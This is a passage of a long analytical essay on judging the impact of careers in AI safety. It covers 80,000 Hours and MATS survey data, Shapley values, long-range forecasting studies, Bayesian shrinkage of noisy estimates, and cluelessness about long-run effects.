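80,000 Hours has been trying to measure its effect on careers for more than a decade, mostly by asking its users. In one survey, 66 of 205 people (32 percent) said it had caused them to change their career plans significantly (80,000 Hours, 2014). The organisation asked them to be "brutally honest", and warned that its own judgement about which changes to count was prone to bias.

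80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) lists 107 significant changes by the end of 2013, each a shift of at least 20 percent in someone's plans that was plausibly due to the organisation. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) gives 453 by the end of 2015, counting a change if the user says that 80,000 Hours caused it and thinks it will increase their lifetime impact. Users therefore judged both the cause and the value of their own changes, and they were reporting intentions. By its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours was also sorting changes by the counterfactual impact it expected from each. This stops a trivial change from counting as much as a major one, but the value assigned to each change is still a guess, now made by the organisation instead of the user.

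Employers are a more independent source. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, reports a survey of 91 employers that identified about 181 new placements through the organisation's job board. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, people from the job board made up about 21 percent of the top candidates. An employer may know where an applicant saw the advertisement, but not whether they would have found the job anyway. The organisation's headhunting figures address that more directly. Since 2023 it has run 491 searches for employers, and it knows of 24 placements where the search made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches, although it may not have heard about all of them.

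Several organisations can take credit for the same career. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59 percent of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum, had also influenced their plans. 80,000 Hours reports that 59 percent of respondents to the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community named it as important for getting involved, though such surveys mostly miss people who have left the community.

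Suppose a researcher needed a careers adviser, a training programme and a grant, and would have done something else if any one of them had been missing. Each has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, so a donor who adds up the effects they report will count three researchers instead of one. The total can also be too low. If either of two programmes would have been enough, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though the researcher needed one of them.

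The *Shapley value* avoids both problems by averaging what each party adds when it joins, over every order in which the parties could have joined. Each of the three necessary parties gets a third of a researcher, and each of the two interchangeable programmes gets half. Sempere mentions it for Miles, who also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund deserves less than full credit for the videos. Shapley values are useful for adding up past results, but someone deciding whether to join or fund one of the parties still needs the counterfactual effect, given what the others are likely to do.

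### Training programmes without a comparison group

Many short fellowships and courses now prepare people to work in AI safety. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) looked at what 17 of them publish about their results. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to the field and had no stake in the programmes. None had published any comparison group, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

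BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says 25 percent of its graduates get impactful roles within six months, but it does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. AI Safety Camp, which runs on at most $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that people who seemed to have entered the field because of the camp may already have been moving into it.

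MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, publishes more than most programmes. Its 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes received 72 responses, a response rate of 46 percent. MATS reports that 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, including 29 percent who were doing so independently. Among all alumni of those programmes, the share would be 36 percent if none of the non-respondents were doing such work and 90 percent if all of them were.

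The survey also contains hints about what alumni would have done without MATS. MATS reports that 78 percent said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, but this figure combines two very different answers. Another 30 percent figure, for those who would have taken part without a stipend, points the other way, because Thomas-Walters notes that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. In another survey, where scholars could choose several answers, MATS found that half might have spent the summer doing independent research.

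In a 2025 survey with 123 responses, the benefits alumni named most often were better skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The unsigned MATS analysis treats these results as an upper bound, because successful alumni were more likely to reply. A stronger CV is also an ambiguous benefit, since it helps its owner get a job, but perhaps only by displacing an equally good candidate.

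Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, so whether they would have entered it eventually is the wrong test. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought their publications forward by more than six months. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results. The funder may therefore know much more than the public, but applicants and smaller donors can't use those findings.

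The closest thing to a controlled study that Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes among attendees of the movement's regional conferences with changes in a comparison group.

### What 80 percent is worth

Suppose 80 percent of a programme's alumni work in the field, compared with 60 percent of comparable rejected applicants. If the alumni would have been at least as likely as the rejected applicants to work in the field without the programme, it raised their share by at most 20 percentage points. They would probably have been more likely to, because the programme picked the people it thought strongest. If 70 percent of them would have entered the field anyway, the effect is 10 points.

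The table shows how much this matters to a funder, assuming the programme has 100 alumni and costs $4 million. All the numbers are invented.

| Alumni who would have entered anyway | Additional people in the field | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $50,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $200,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $400,000 |

Even these figures hold only if the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. If equally good candidates would have filled half of them, the cost per additional person doubles again. The rejected applicants may also have joined other fellowships, so the 60 percent may include the effect of that training. In that case, 60 percent is the right baseline for deciding whether to fund one more programme, but too high for judging whether training works at all.

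Thomas-Walters proposes removing most of the selection effect with a *regression discontinuity* study, which compares the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below a programme's cut-off. Programmes already score their applicants, and those on either side of the cut-off are probably very similar, so the study treats a sudden jump in outcomes there as the effect of the programme. She suggests checking public profiles to see who is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, so nobody would have to answer a survey.

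Most programmes are too small to do this alone. With 60 alumni and 60 rejected applicants, a measured difference of 20 points has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. With 30 in each group, the margin is about 23 points, so the true effect could be zero. Thomas-Walters would combine data from several programmes. Some rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Researchers would need to decide in advance how to count someone who gets in on the second attempt.

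The result would apply only to people near the cut-off. If a few outstanding participants produce most of a programme's value, a study of borderline applicants could miss it. But outstanding applicants are also most likely to succeed without help, so the programme's effect on them is not necessarily larger.

### Judging a person early

People at the start of a career have short track records, and the evidence suggests that early impressions of them are only moderately reliable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers seemed. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings changed considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

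An unsigned working analysis from MATS (2026) covers more people. In three cohorts, the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Multiplying the square root of such a figure by the number of standard deviations an application is from the average gives a forecast of the rating, also in standard deviations. An application two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2 percent, therefore predicts a rating between 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations above average, which is somewhere between the top 28 percent and the top 12 percent. The predicted rating is good, but much less exceptional than the application.

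A coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings afterwards. The test may still be useful, because MATS tended to admit people who had done well on it, and a test looks less informative when people with low scores are missing. The ratings are also imperfect, since mentors who scored a fellow highly on one quality tended to score them highly on the others.

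Past work of the same kind seems to be a better guide. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an applicant's publication record was the strongest predictor of later publication in the two cohorts for which reviewers had scored it. The samples were small, and the analysts tested their model on the same people used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Sempere likewise found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did better. But Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* that publications during a PhD did not predict which researchers would end up in a favourable workplace after postgraduate training.

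Weak prediction does more harm when results are heavily skewed. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will eventually produce half of its valuable work, and a selection process has a 50 percent chance of placing that person in the top quarter. That is twice the chance a lottery would give, but a funder who supports only the top quarter will still miss that person half the time. This favours giving small grants or short trials to more people and expanding support once there is work to judge. The case for supporting more people is weaker when each place takes up a scarce mentor's time.

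The most relevant part of the safety-role candidate's record is whether she has ever persuaded an organisation to change how it works. One success would be a reason to raise the 0.1 estimate of her chance of changing company practice, as long as she also counts the times she tried and failed.

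## How fast predictions lose accuracy and how far to discount them

A track record helps people predict what someone will do over the next few years. A long-horizon case also relies on predictions about decades or centuries, which nobody can check before acting on them. If predictions lose accuracy slowly as they extend further into the future, the safety-role candidate can give real weight to effects a century away, but if they lose it quickly, a small benefit next year may deserve more weight than an enormous estimated benefit in 2150.

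### Why old forecasts teach so little

The obvious test is to check how many old long-range forecasts came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn much. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 had automation advancing by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a good chess program counts as one. Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had expected to be. The forecasts usually had no simple baseline to compare them with, such as extending a trend, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their answers.

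Muehlhauser (2017) examined the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. These include widespread business use of computers, which happened, and human hibernation for months at a time, which didn't. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them, so Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident. Whether 45 percent is a bad score is harder to judge, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 what they expected.

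### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Philip Tetlock, one of the psychologists behind the Good Judgment Project, collected better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely certain political events were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the predictions in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

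Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, some through secession and some between neighbouring states. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The *Brier score* measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

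| Question | Years ahead | Always predicting no change | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate over longer periods, but even at 25 years the forecasters did better than someone who always predicted no change. On nuclear weapons, specialists were clearly more accurate than generalists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases where a country did become a nuclear power and 9 percent to the rest, while generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew two and a half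 times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the results differ because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes.

The case for taking a job at an AI company depends on both kinds of prediction. The candidate has to predict, for example, whether a method for testing AI models will still work on more capable ones, which is partly an engineering question, and whether the company will keep using it under a new chief executive. The second prediction is closer to the question about borders, so long experience of company politics may improve it less than the candidate hopes.

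The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers in the period, forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the scale forced them to choose between 0 and 10 percent for unlikely events. When the researchers extended their curves beyond 25 years, forecasts about borders became no better than a constant 50 percent just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still beat that baseline after a century. But a constant 50 percent is easy to beat when events are rare, and always predicting no change beat it easily at 25 years. The curves are also weak evidence about years 25 to 100, because they rest on only three time points.

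Their results on nuclear war are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the others put it at 18 percent. None was used, so the specialists scored better. Over 100 years, however, the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40 and 42 percent, so their records don't help anyone choose between the century-long forecasts. The records are also fragile, because the specialists would have had the worse scores if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007.

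Working out how risk accumulates over time would have improved the forecasts. An event with a constant annual probability *f* has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* of happening at least once in *T* years, so a risk of 1 percent a year becomes 63 percent over a century. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening within five years should therefore give it a 41 percent chance within 25 years if the annual risk stays constant, but most forecasters raised their numbers by less than this. Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, especially at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more complicated method of combining them.

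Economic forecasts have a similar limit. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested six statistical models on 136 long series of economic data from up to 18 countries and found that forecasts could be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but not 50 (quoted in himaginary's 2026 blog post, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*). A well-calibrated forecast can still be vague, because its 80 percent range only has to contain the result 80 percent of the time, however wide that range is.

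Forecasts about AI have gone wrong much sooner than that. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, collected forecasts from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. When it checked the near-term forecasts, AI had progressed faster than either group predicted. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have helped, because both were wrong in the same direction. A three-year forecast about a fast-moving technology can be worse than a 25-year forecast about nuclear weapons, so the number of years is only a rough guide to how much to trust a prediction.

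### Predicting effects is a different task

All these forecasts are about what the world will be like. The case for a career choice needs a forecast of its counterfactual effect, which is how different the world will be because someone took the job.

The economist David Rhys Bernard notes that most research on forecasting is about states of the world, although people who want to improve the world need forecasts of effects. He makes this point in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on Manifund, a site where people fund projects. Effects can be measured in randomised trials by comparing people who received a treatment with people who didn't. To avoid waiting ten years for the answers, he used trials that were already well under way, showed forecasters only the early results, typically from about two years in, and asked them to predict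 the later ones.

Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger ran this test on seven trials whose effects researchers had tracked for at least five years. They collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people, and there was some evidence that the forecasters also beat the academics. But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the treatment or information about the local setting, and found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy.

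In an earlier account on Manifund of the study, Bernard reports that the forecasters were better than academics at giving a range of likely effects, but no better at picking the single most likely one. All the groups were overconfident.

People also tend to overestimate effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined all 100 projects posted on a prediction platform between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in a field did not increase accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), behavioural scientists expected text messages to produce 4.5 extra vaccinations per hundred people, but they produced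 2.1 in the trial. Scientists who had run more experiments were less biased.

The candidate could respond by halving her estimate of how much she would reduce the risk. But she may also have overestimated the speed-up her joining would cause. Halving both estimates reduces the expected benefit from 5 in a million to 2.5 in a million, and the expected harm from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. The net benefit falls from 3 in a million to 1.5 in a million but is still positive. She would need a separate reason to halve only one estimate.

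I expect predictions about her job to be less accurate than predictions about these trials. The forecasters in Bernard and Schoenegger's study knew how large the effect had been after a couple of years. Nobody has that much information about how one hire changes the risk from AI.

### How long an effect lasts

Suppose the candidate's estimate of the immediate effect is right. She still has to work out how long the effect will last. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this by supposing that each year there is some chance of an outside event that wipes out the difference an action has made. If that chance is a constant *r* per year, the probability that the effect survives to time *t* is

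e^(−*rt*).

Adding up this probability over all future years gives 1/*r*, the total number of years of benefit the action is worth. If *r* is 1 percent a year, 37 percent of the effect remains after a century and the total is 100 years. If *r* is 0.1 percent a year, the total is 1,000 years.

For someone who lowers the risk of extinction, the effect is humanity's survival, and *r* is the annual risk that something else later causes extinction. The table applies this to the candidate's invented net benefit of 3 in a million, using Thornley's figure of ten billion lives per century.

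| Annual chance that the effect ends | Remaining after 100 years | Remaining after 1,000 years | Years of benefit in total | Expected future lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent | 100 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 1 million | 300 million |

The last row matches the 10^14 future lives in Thornley's estimate, so anyone who uses that figure is in effect assuming that the later risk averages about one in a million a year. The number of future lives depends on this assumption, which may be reasonable if humanity reaches a very safe state and stays there, as Greaves and MacAskill think possible. Past survival does little to narrow the range of plausible risks. As described earlier, we can count from the origin of our species, which implies an annual risk of about 1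 in 300,000, or from 1945, which implies about 1 percent.

The result is even more sensitive to *r* if the benefit grows over time. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that expands through space, so that its value increases with the cube of time. The total is then proportional to 1/*r*^4, so making *r* ten times smaller makes the total 10,000 times larger. He finds that longtermism compares favourably in these models if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some assumptions about the world its advantage depends on very small probabilities of enormous payoffs.

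Someone who is unsure of *r* shouldn't just use the average rate. If she thinks 1 percent and 0.1 percent are equally likely, the average rate is 0.55 percent, which gives a total of about 180 years. But the average of the two totals is 550 years, because the effect lasts ten times as long if the low rate is correct. After 1,000 years, the chance that the effect remains is 18 percent, while the average rate would give 0.4 percent. *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence*, a working paper in economics, finds the same pattern in forecasts: when people are uncertain about persistence, their forecasts become more persistent, and they overreact at long horizons. Averaging over *r* is mathematically correct, but the most optimistic rate a person takes seriously then largely determines the value of the distant future, so she needs a good reason for including that rate.

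Some long-run plans depend less on distant forecasts than they seem to. The paper *Prediction* models someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment, and finds that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when adjusting is expensive. A career allows some of this flexibility, so someone who plans to review her job every two years can rely mostly on two-year forecasts. But this reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, or to anything else that can't be reversed when a better forecast arrives.

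### Combining an estimate with a prior

An estimate can also be wrong from the start. In a 2011 essay for GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky argued that people shouldn't take estimates of expected value literally, even if the estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. They should combine each estimate with a *prior*, their belief about such options before making the estimate, to get a *posterior*. The rougher the estimate, the closer the posterior should stay to the prior.

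If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the prior is centred on zero, the correction is

posterior = signal × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

The *signal* is the estimate, and the noise variance measures how far such estimates tend to be from the true value. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD). Suppose options of this kind typically differ in value by 1 unit (the prior SD), and an estimate of 10 has a noise SD of 3. The posterior is 10 × 1 / (1 + 9) = 1, so the estimate is discounted by nine tenths.

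This discounting can change which option looks better. Suppose, with the same prior, one job has an estimated value of 10 with a noise SD of 5, and another has an estimated value of 1 with a noise SD of 1. The first estimate shrinks to 0.38 and the second to 0.5, so the second job now looks slightly better.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the noise in the candidate's estimate has an SD of 6 in a million, and that before making it she thought the effects of such jobs averaged zero with an SD of 2 in a million. The estimate gets a weight of 4 / (4 + 36), or one tenth, so her expected net benefit falls from 3 to 0.3 in a million. Among people alive today, that is 2,400 expected lives saved instead of 24,000.

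Choosing between options creates a further problem, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler call the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose someone estimates the value of ten jobs that are all worth nothing, and her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking job will, on average, look worth about 1.54. With 100 such jobs, it will look worth about 2.5. Her estimates don't favour any job, but she will still be disappointed with the one she picks, because the highest estimate is usually too high.

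If all the estimates are equally noisy, the curse doesn't make the choice wrong. Suppose the true values of the ten jobs have an SD of 1, and the noise also has an SD of 1. On average, the best-looking job will look worth 2.2 and actually be worth 1.1, which is still much better than a job picked at random. The curse does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. If the ten options are again worthless, but five have a noise SD of 1 and five have a noise SD of 3, the highest estimate will average 1.2 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. Estimates for long-horizon options tend to be noisier, so these options will often come top of a list even if they are no better than the rest. Combining each estimate with a suitable prior corrects for this, because it shrinks noisy estimates more.

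### An estimate of the discount from data

If noise grows with distance into the future, the same formula gives a discount that increases over time. David Rhys Bernard tried to measure this increase in *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He used eight development economics trials of treatments such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with results measured 5 to 20 years later. He predicted these results by estimating from other data how early outcomes relate to later ones, then applying that relationship to each trial's early results.

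Unlike most of the human forecasts, these predictions were too low on average, so he first corrected for that bias. He then compared predictions of the same result made from different distances, such as the effect of deworming on income after ten years, predicted from two years of data and from six. This kept him from mistaking the difficulty of a question for the effect of distance. In his preferred estimate, the squared error rose by 0.0009 a year, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcomes. He used 0.054, the variance of the trials' actual effects, as the prior variance.

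The summary page gives two figures for how long it takes until only 10 percent of the signal remains, 561 years and 1,600 years. The full Rethink Priorities report supports 561. The signal falls to 10 percent when the noise variance is nine times the prior variance. With a prior variance of 0.054 and noise variance growing by 0.0009 a year, that takes 9 × 0.054 / 0.0009 = 540 years, or 561 with a less rounded growth rate. For it to take 1,600 years, the noise variance would have to grow only about a third as fast as Bernard reports. The larger figure appears only in the introduction and may be left over from an earlier draft.

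Bernard also tried other assumptions.

| How the noise grows | Years until 10 percent of the signal remains |
|---|---|
| Preferred estimate | 561 |
| Upper end of its 95 percent range | 158 |
| Estimate that ignores differences in difficulty | 187 |
| Upper end of that range | 84 |
| Growth speeds up over time | 68 |
| Growth slows down over time | 13,276 |

On the preferred estimate, half of the signal remains after about 62 years and 6 percent after 1,000 years. This discount behaves differently from Tarsney's. It is steeper at first than a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year, but it flattens out and the remaining signal never becomes negligible, so the discounted total keeps growing, though very slowly. If the estimated benefit is the same every year for a billion years, the discounted total equals only about 1,000 years of benefit.

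That would greatly reduce the case for working on the far future, but it's doubtful that the discount applies to extinction in this way. Bernard's model treats each year's benefit as a separate quantity to predict. But if humanity goes extinct this century, there will certainly be no people in the year 5000, and we don't need a 3,000-year forecast to know that. It's harder to predict whether the candidate's work changes the risk at all and whether humanity would otherwise survive that long. Uncertainty about the work's effect reduces the value of every later year by the same proportion, and *r* already covers uncertainty about survival. Bernard acknowledges that a model like Tarsney's might suit such cases better, but says its quantities would be much harder to estimate. He still thinks his own model can be used, because the difference between a safer world and a more dangerous one is a stream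 of value over time.

### Does the prior decide the answer?

A normal prior centred on zero shrinks every estimate towards zero, so a critic could say that it builds in the conclusion. Bernard defends zero as a starting point for an option picked at random, because most social programmes don't work and a good effect seems no likelier than a bad one. He accepts that zero can be wrong for options someone has already screened. If the signal is 1 and is as noisy as the prior, a prior centred on 0 gives an estimate of 0.5, and one centred on 0.5 gives 0.75. But whoever did the screening should have started much closer to zero. A candidate who chooses from a list of recommended jobs can start with a higher prior if she has some reason to think the people who made the list can tell good jobs from bad ones.

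The width of the prior matters more than its centre. An estimate of 10 with a noise SD of 3 becomes 1 if the prior SD is 1, 5 if it is 3, and 9.2 if it is 10. For his trials, Bernard could calculate the width from effects that researchers had measured. There are no such measurements for careers in AI safety, so the critic is right that much of the answer comes from an assumption. But taking the estimate literally also involves an assumption, because it amounts to using an infinitely wide prior, on which a job that saves ten lives was no more plausible to begin with than one that saves ten trillion.

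Bernard also grants that real distributions often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows. This can greatly change how far an estimate should be discounted. Suppose 99 percent of options come from the prior with an SD of 1, and the other 1 percent are exceptional and come from a prior with an SD of 10. An estimate of 20 with a noise SD of 3 would shrink to 2 under the plain normal prior, but only to about 18 under the mixed prior. An ordinary option would almost never produce such a high estimate, so this one is almost certainly exceptional.

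But errors can have heavy tails too. Suppose that one estimate in ten contains a serious mistake, such as a wrong model, which raises its noise SD from 3 to 10. The same estimate of 20 now shrinks to about 2 again, because it is much more likely to be a mistake about an ordinary option than a sound estimate of an exceptional one. So believing that some careers are hundreds of times better than others doesn't by itself justify taking a very high estimate at face value. The estimator also has to show that serious mistakes in such estimates are rarer than exceptional careers.

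The hardest objection to answer is that 20 years of data are being extended over centuries. Bernard calls it a "heroic assumption" that noise keeps growing at the same rate. Even within the 20 years, the growth he measured was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and if it were zero, more distant effects would need no extra discount. The trials may also have been unusually easy to predict, because researchers are more likely to follow up treatments that worked well early on. Bernard also kept the prior variance constant, although people may start out less certain about distant effects. If the prior variance grew as fast as the noise, the discount would be the same at every distance. One commenter on the report thinks the prior variance should shrink instead, because an action is likely to have less effect in 10 million years than in ten. The commenter suspects that only 10 percent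 of the signal would remain after less than a century.

The range from 68 to 13,276 years is therefore more informative than the figure of 561, because it shows how much a person has to assume to choose a discount for the year 3000, even though it doesn't provide a reliable one. The basic correction doesn't depend on the extrapolation. Someone who makes an estimate in an afternoon from three guesses should shrink it simply because it is noisy, even if it concerns next year.

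People can also shrink an estimate too much. Bernard warns that if an estimate already relies on someone's prior beliefs, combining it with the prior again counts those beliefs twice. If the candidate has already lowered her chance of changing company practice to match the base rate, the fact that most such efforts fail is no reason to shrink that number again. The same goes for persistence. She should put her best guess about *r* into the estimate, then shrink the whole estimate once, according to how wrong such estimates tend to be.

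A prior centred on zero can only shrink her expected net benefit, but a prior centred on harm can turn it into an expected harm. If she had started out thinking that safety jobs at AI companies increase the risk by 1 in a million on average, the same estimate of a 3 in a million reduction, still with a weight of one tenth, would leave her expecting an increase of 0.6 in a million. Her choice would then depend on her initial beliefs about such jobs. The noise in the formula also covers only errors in estimating effects she has thought of, so it doesn't account for unawareness, the failure to conceive of some consequences at all.

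## When the direction of the long-run effect is unknown

The corrections for noise and persistence assume that the candidate has some evidence about whether her job would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have no such evidence about the total effects of anything they do, because the effects they can foresee are a tiny share of the total and the rest could easily outweigh them.

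Greaves rejects two ways of escaping this conclusion. The first, suggested by the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, is that effects die away like ripples on a pond. But even helping an old lady across the road can change who is born, and the number of people affected tends to grow with each generation. The second is that good and bad unforeseen effects will nearly cancel out. But if each one adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total is on average about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 800 after a million. So the unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh a foreseeable benefit of one unit.

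Greaves herself replies that such effects cancel out in expected value when there is no reason to expect them to favour either option. Suppose the candidate has two similar job offers, one in London and one in Manchester. Moving to London could lead to the birth of a dictator, but it is equally plausible that moving to Manchester would. This is *simple cluelessness*, which Greaves thinks is harmless.

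Lenman would object that this reply relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. The rule leads to contradictions if applied without limits. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves agrees that the unlimited rule is false, but she thinks some narrower version must be true, because doctors and statisticians rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to state it. The two job offers look like a safe case for the narrower version, since each story has an exact counterpart.

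### Reasons on both sides

The safety role at the AI company is different because the opposing arguments about it aren't symmetrical. The argument that safety staff make a catastrophe less likely depends on how companies respond to their own staff, while the argument that they speed the company up depends on competition between companies and on how much time society needs to prepare.

Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. It arises when someone has reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act tend to be substantially better, has other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and can't tell how to weigh them against each other. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. They don't count the effect on population size, which could be larger, and there are serious arguments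 both that this effect is good and that it is bad. Greaves argues that inconclusive arguments on both sides are no reason to set the probability at exactly one half, though she doesn't conclude that bednets do harm.

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, whose author had spent two years working only on AI safety, applies the idea to careers. If humanity survives, it might spread factory farming to other planets, so even successful safety work could lead to vast suffering. The essay also mentions Open Philanthropy's early funding of OpenAI, which may have increased the extinction risk it was supposed to reduce. The worry about factory farming is different, because it implies that reducing extinction risk might itself be bad. Someone choosing a career could resolve one of these problems without resolving the other.

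### Holding a range of probabilities

When the evidence doesn't single out one probability, a person can hold an *imprecise credence*, a set or range of probabilities. Greaves models such a person as having many complete sets of probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. The person works out each option's expected value under every set. One option is better than another if its expected value is higher under all of them. If the order differs between sets, the person can't rank the two options.

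Suppose the evidence in the invented example allows any speed-up figure from 4 to 12 in a million. Taking the job could then do anything from reducing risk by 3 in a million to increasing it by 1 in a million, so the candidate can't say whether taking it is better or worse than turning it down.

Nor are the two options equally good. Suppose the company offers to pay for an extra safety measure if she joins, which would reduce the risk by a further 0.1 in a million. If the options had been equally good, this offer would make the job the better one. But the effect now ranges from a reduction of 3.1 to an increase of 0.9 in a million, so she still can't rank them. The measure would have to reduce the risk by more than 1 in a million for the job to be clearly better. Greaves makes a related point with Buridan's ass, the animal in an old philosophical story that starved because it couldn't choose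 between two equally good options. A person who knows that two options are equally good can toss a coin without worry, but someone facing complex cluelessness doesn't know that they are equally good.

Options can have overlapping ranges and still be easy to rank. Suppose another role at the same company would speed up AI by the same amount but always reduce the risk by 0.5 in a million more. The two roles' ranges overlap, but the second role is better whatever the speed-up figure is, so she should prefer it. Imprecise credences are therefore less of a problem when she is choosing between two similar roles than when she is deciding whether to join the company at all.

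A critic could tell her to settle on one number by averaging the possible figures, but two reasonable ways of weighting them neutrally can lead to opposite decisions. If she gives every figure between 4 and 12 the same weight, the average is 8 and the job reduces the risk by 1 in a million, so she should take it. But suppose she knows only that the figure lies between 1 and 30 in a million. If she spreads her credence evenly over the figures, the average is 15.5 and the job increases the risk by about 2.8 in a million. If she instead treats each doubling as equally likely, so that a figure between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 10 and 20, the average is about 8.5 and the job reduces the risk by about 0.7 in a million.

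Greaves allows that the critic may still be right, and that rational people must settle on a credence however they can. She also points out that many ordinary decisions, such as which job to accept or whether to have children, involve strong reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. Either people who worry about cluelessness in their giving are worrying too much, or something besides conflicting reasons explains the worry.

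### The argument from unawareness

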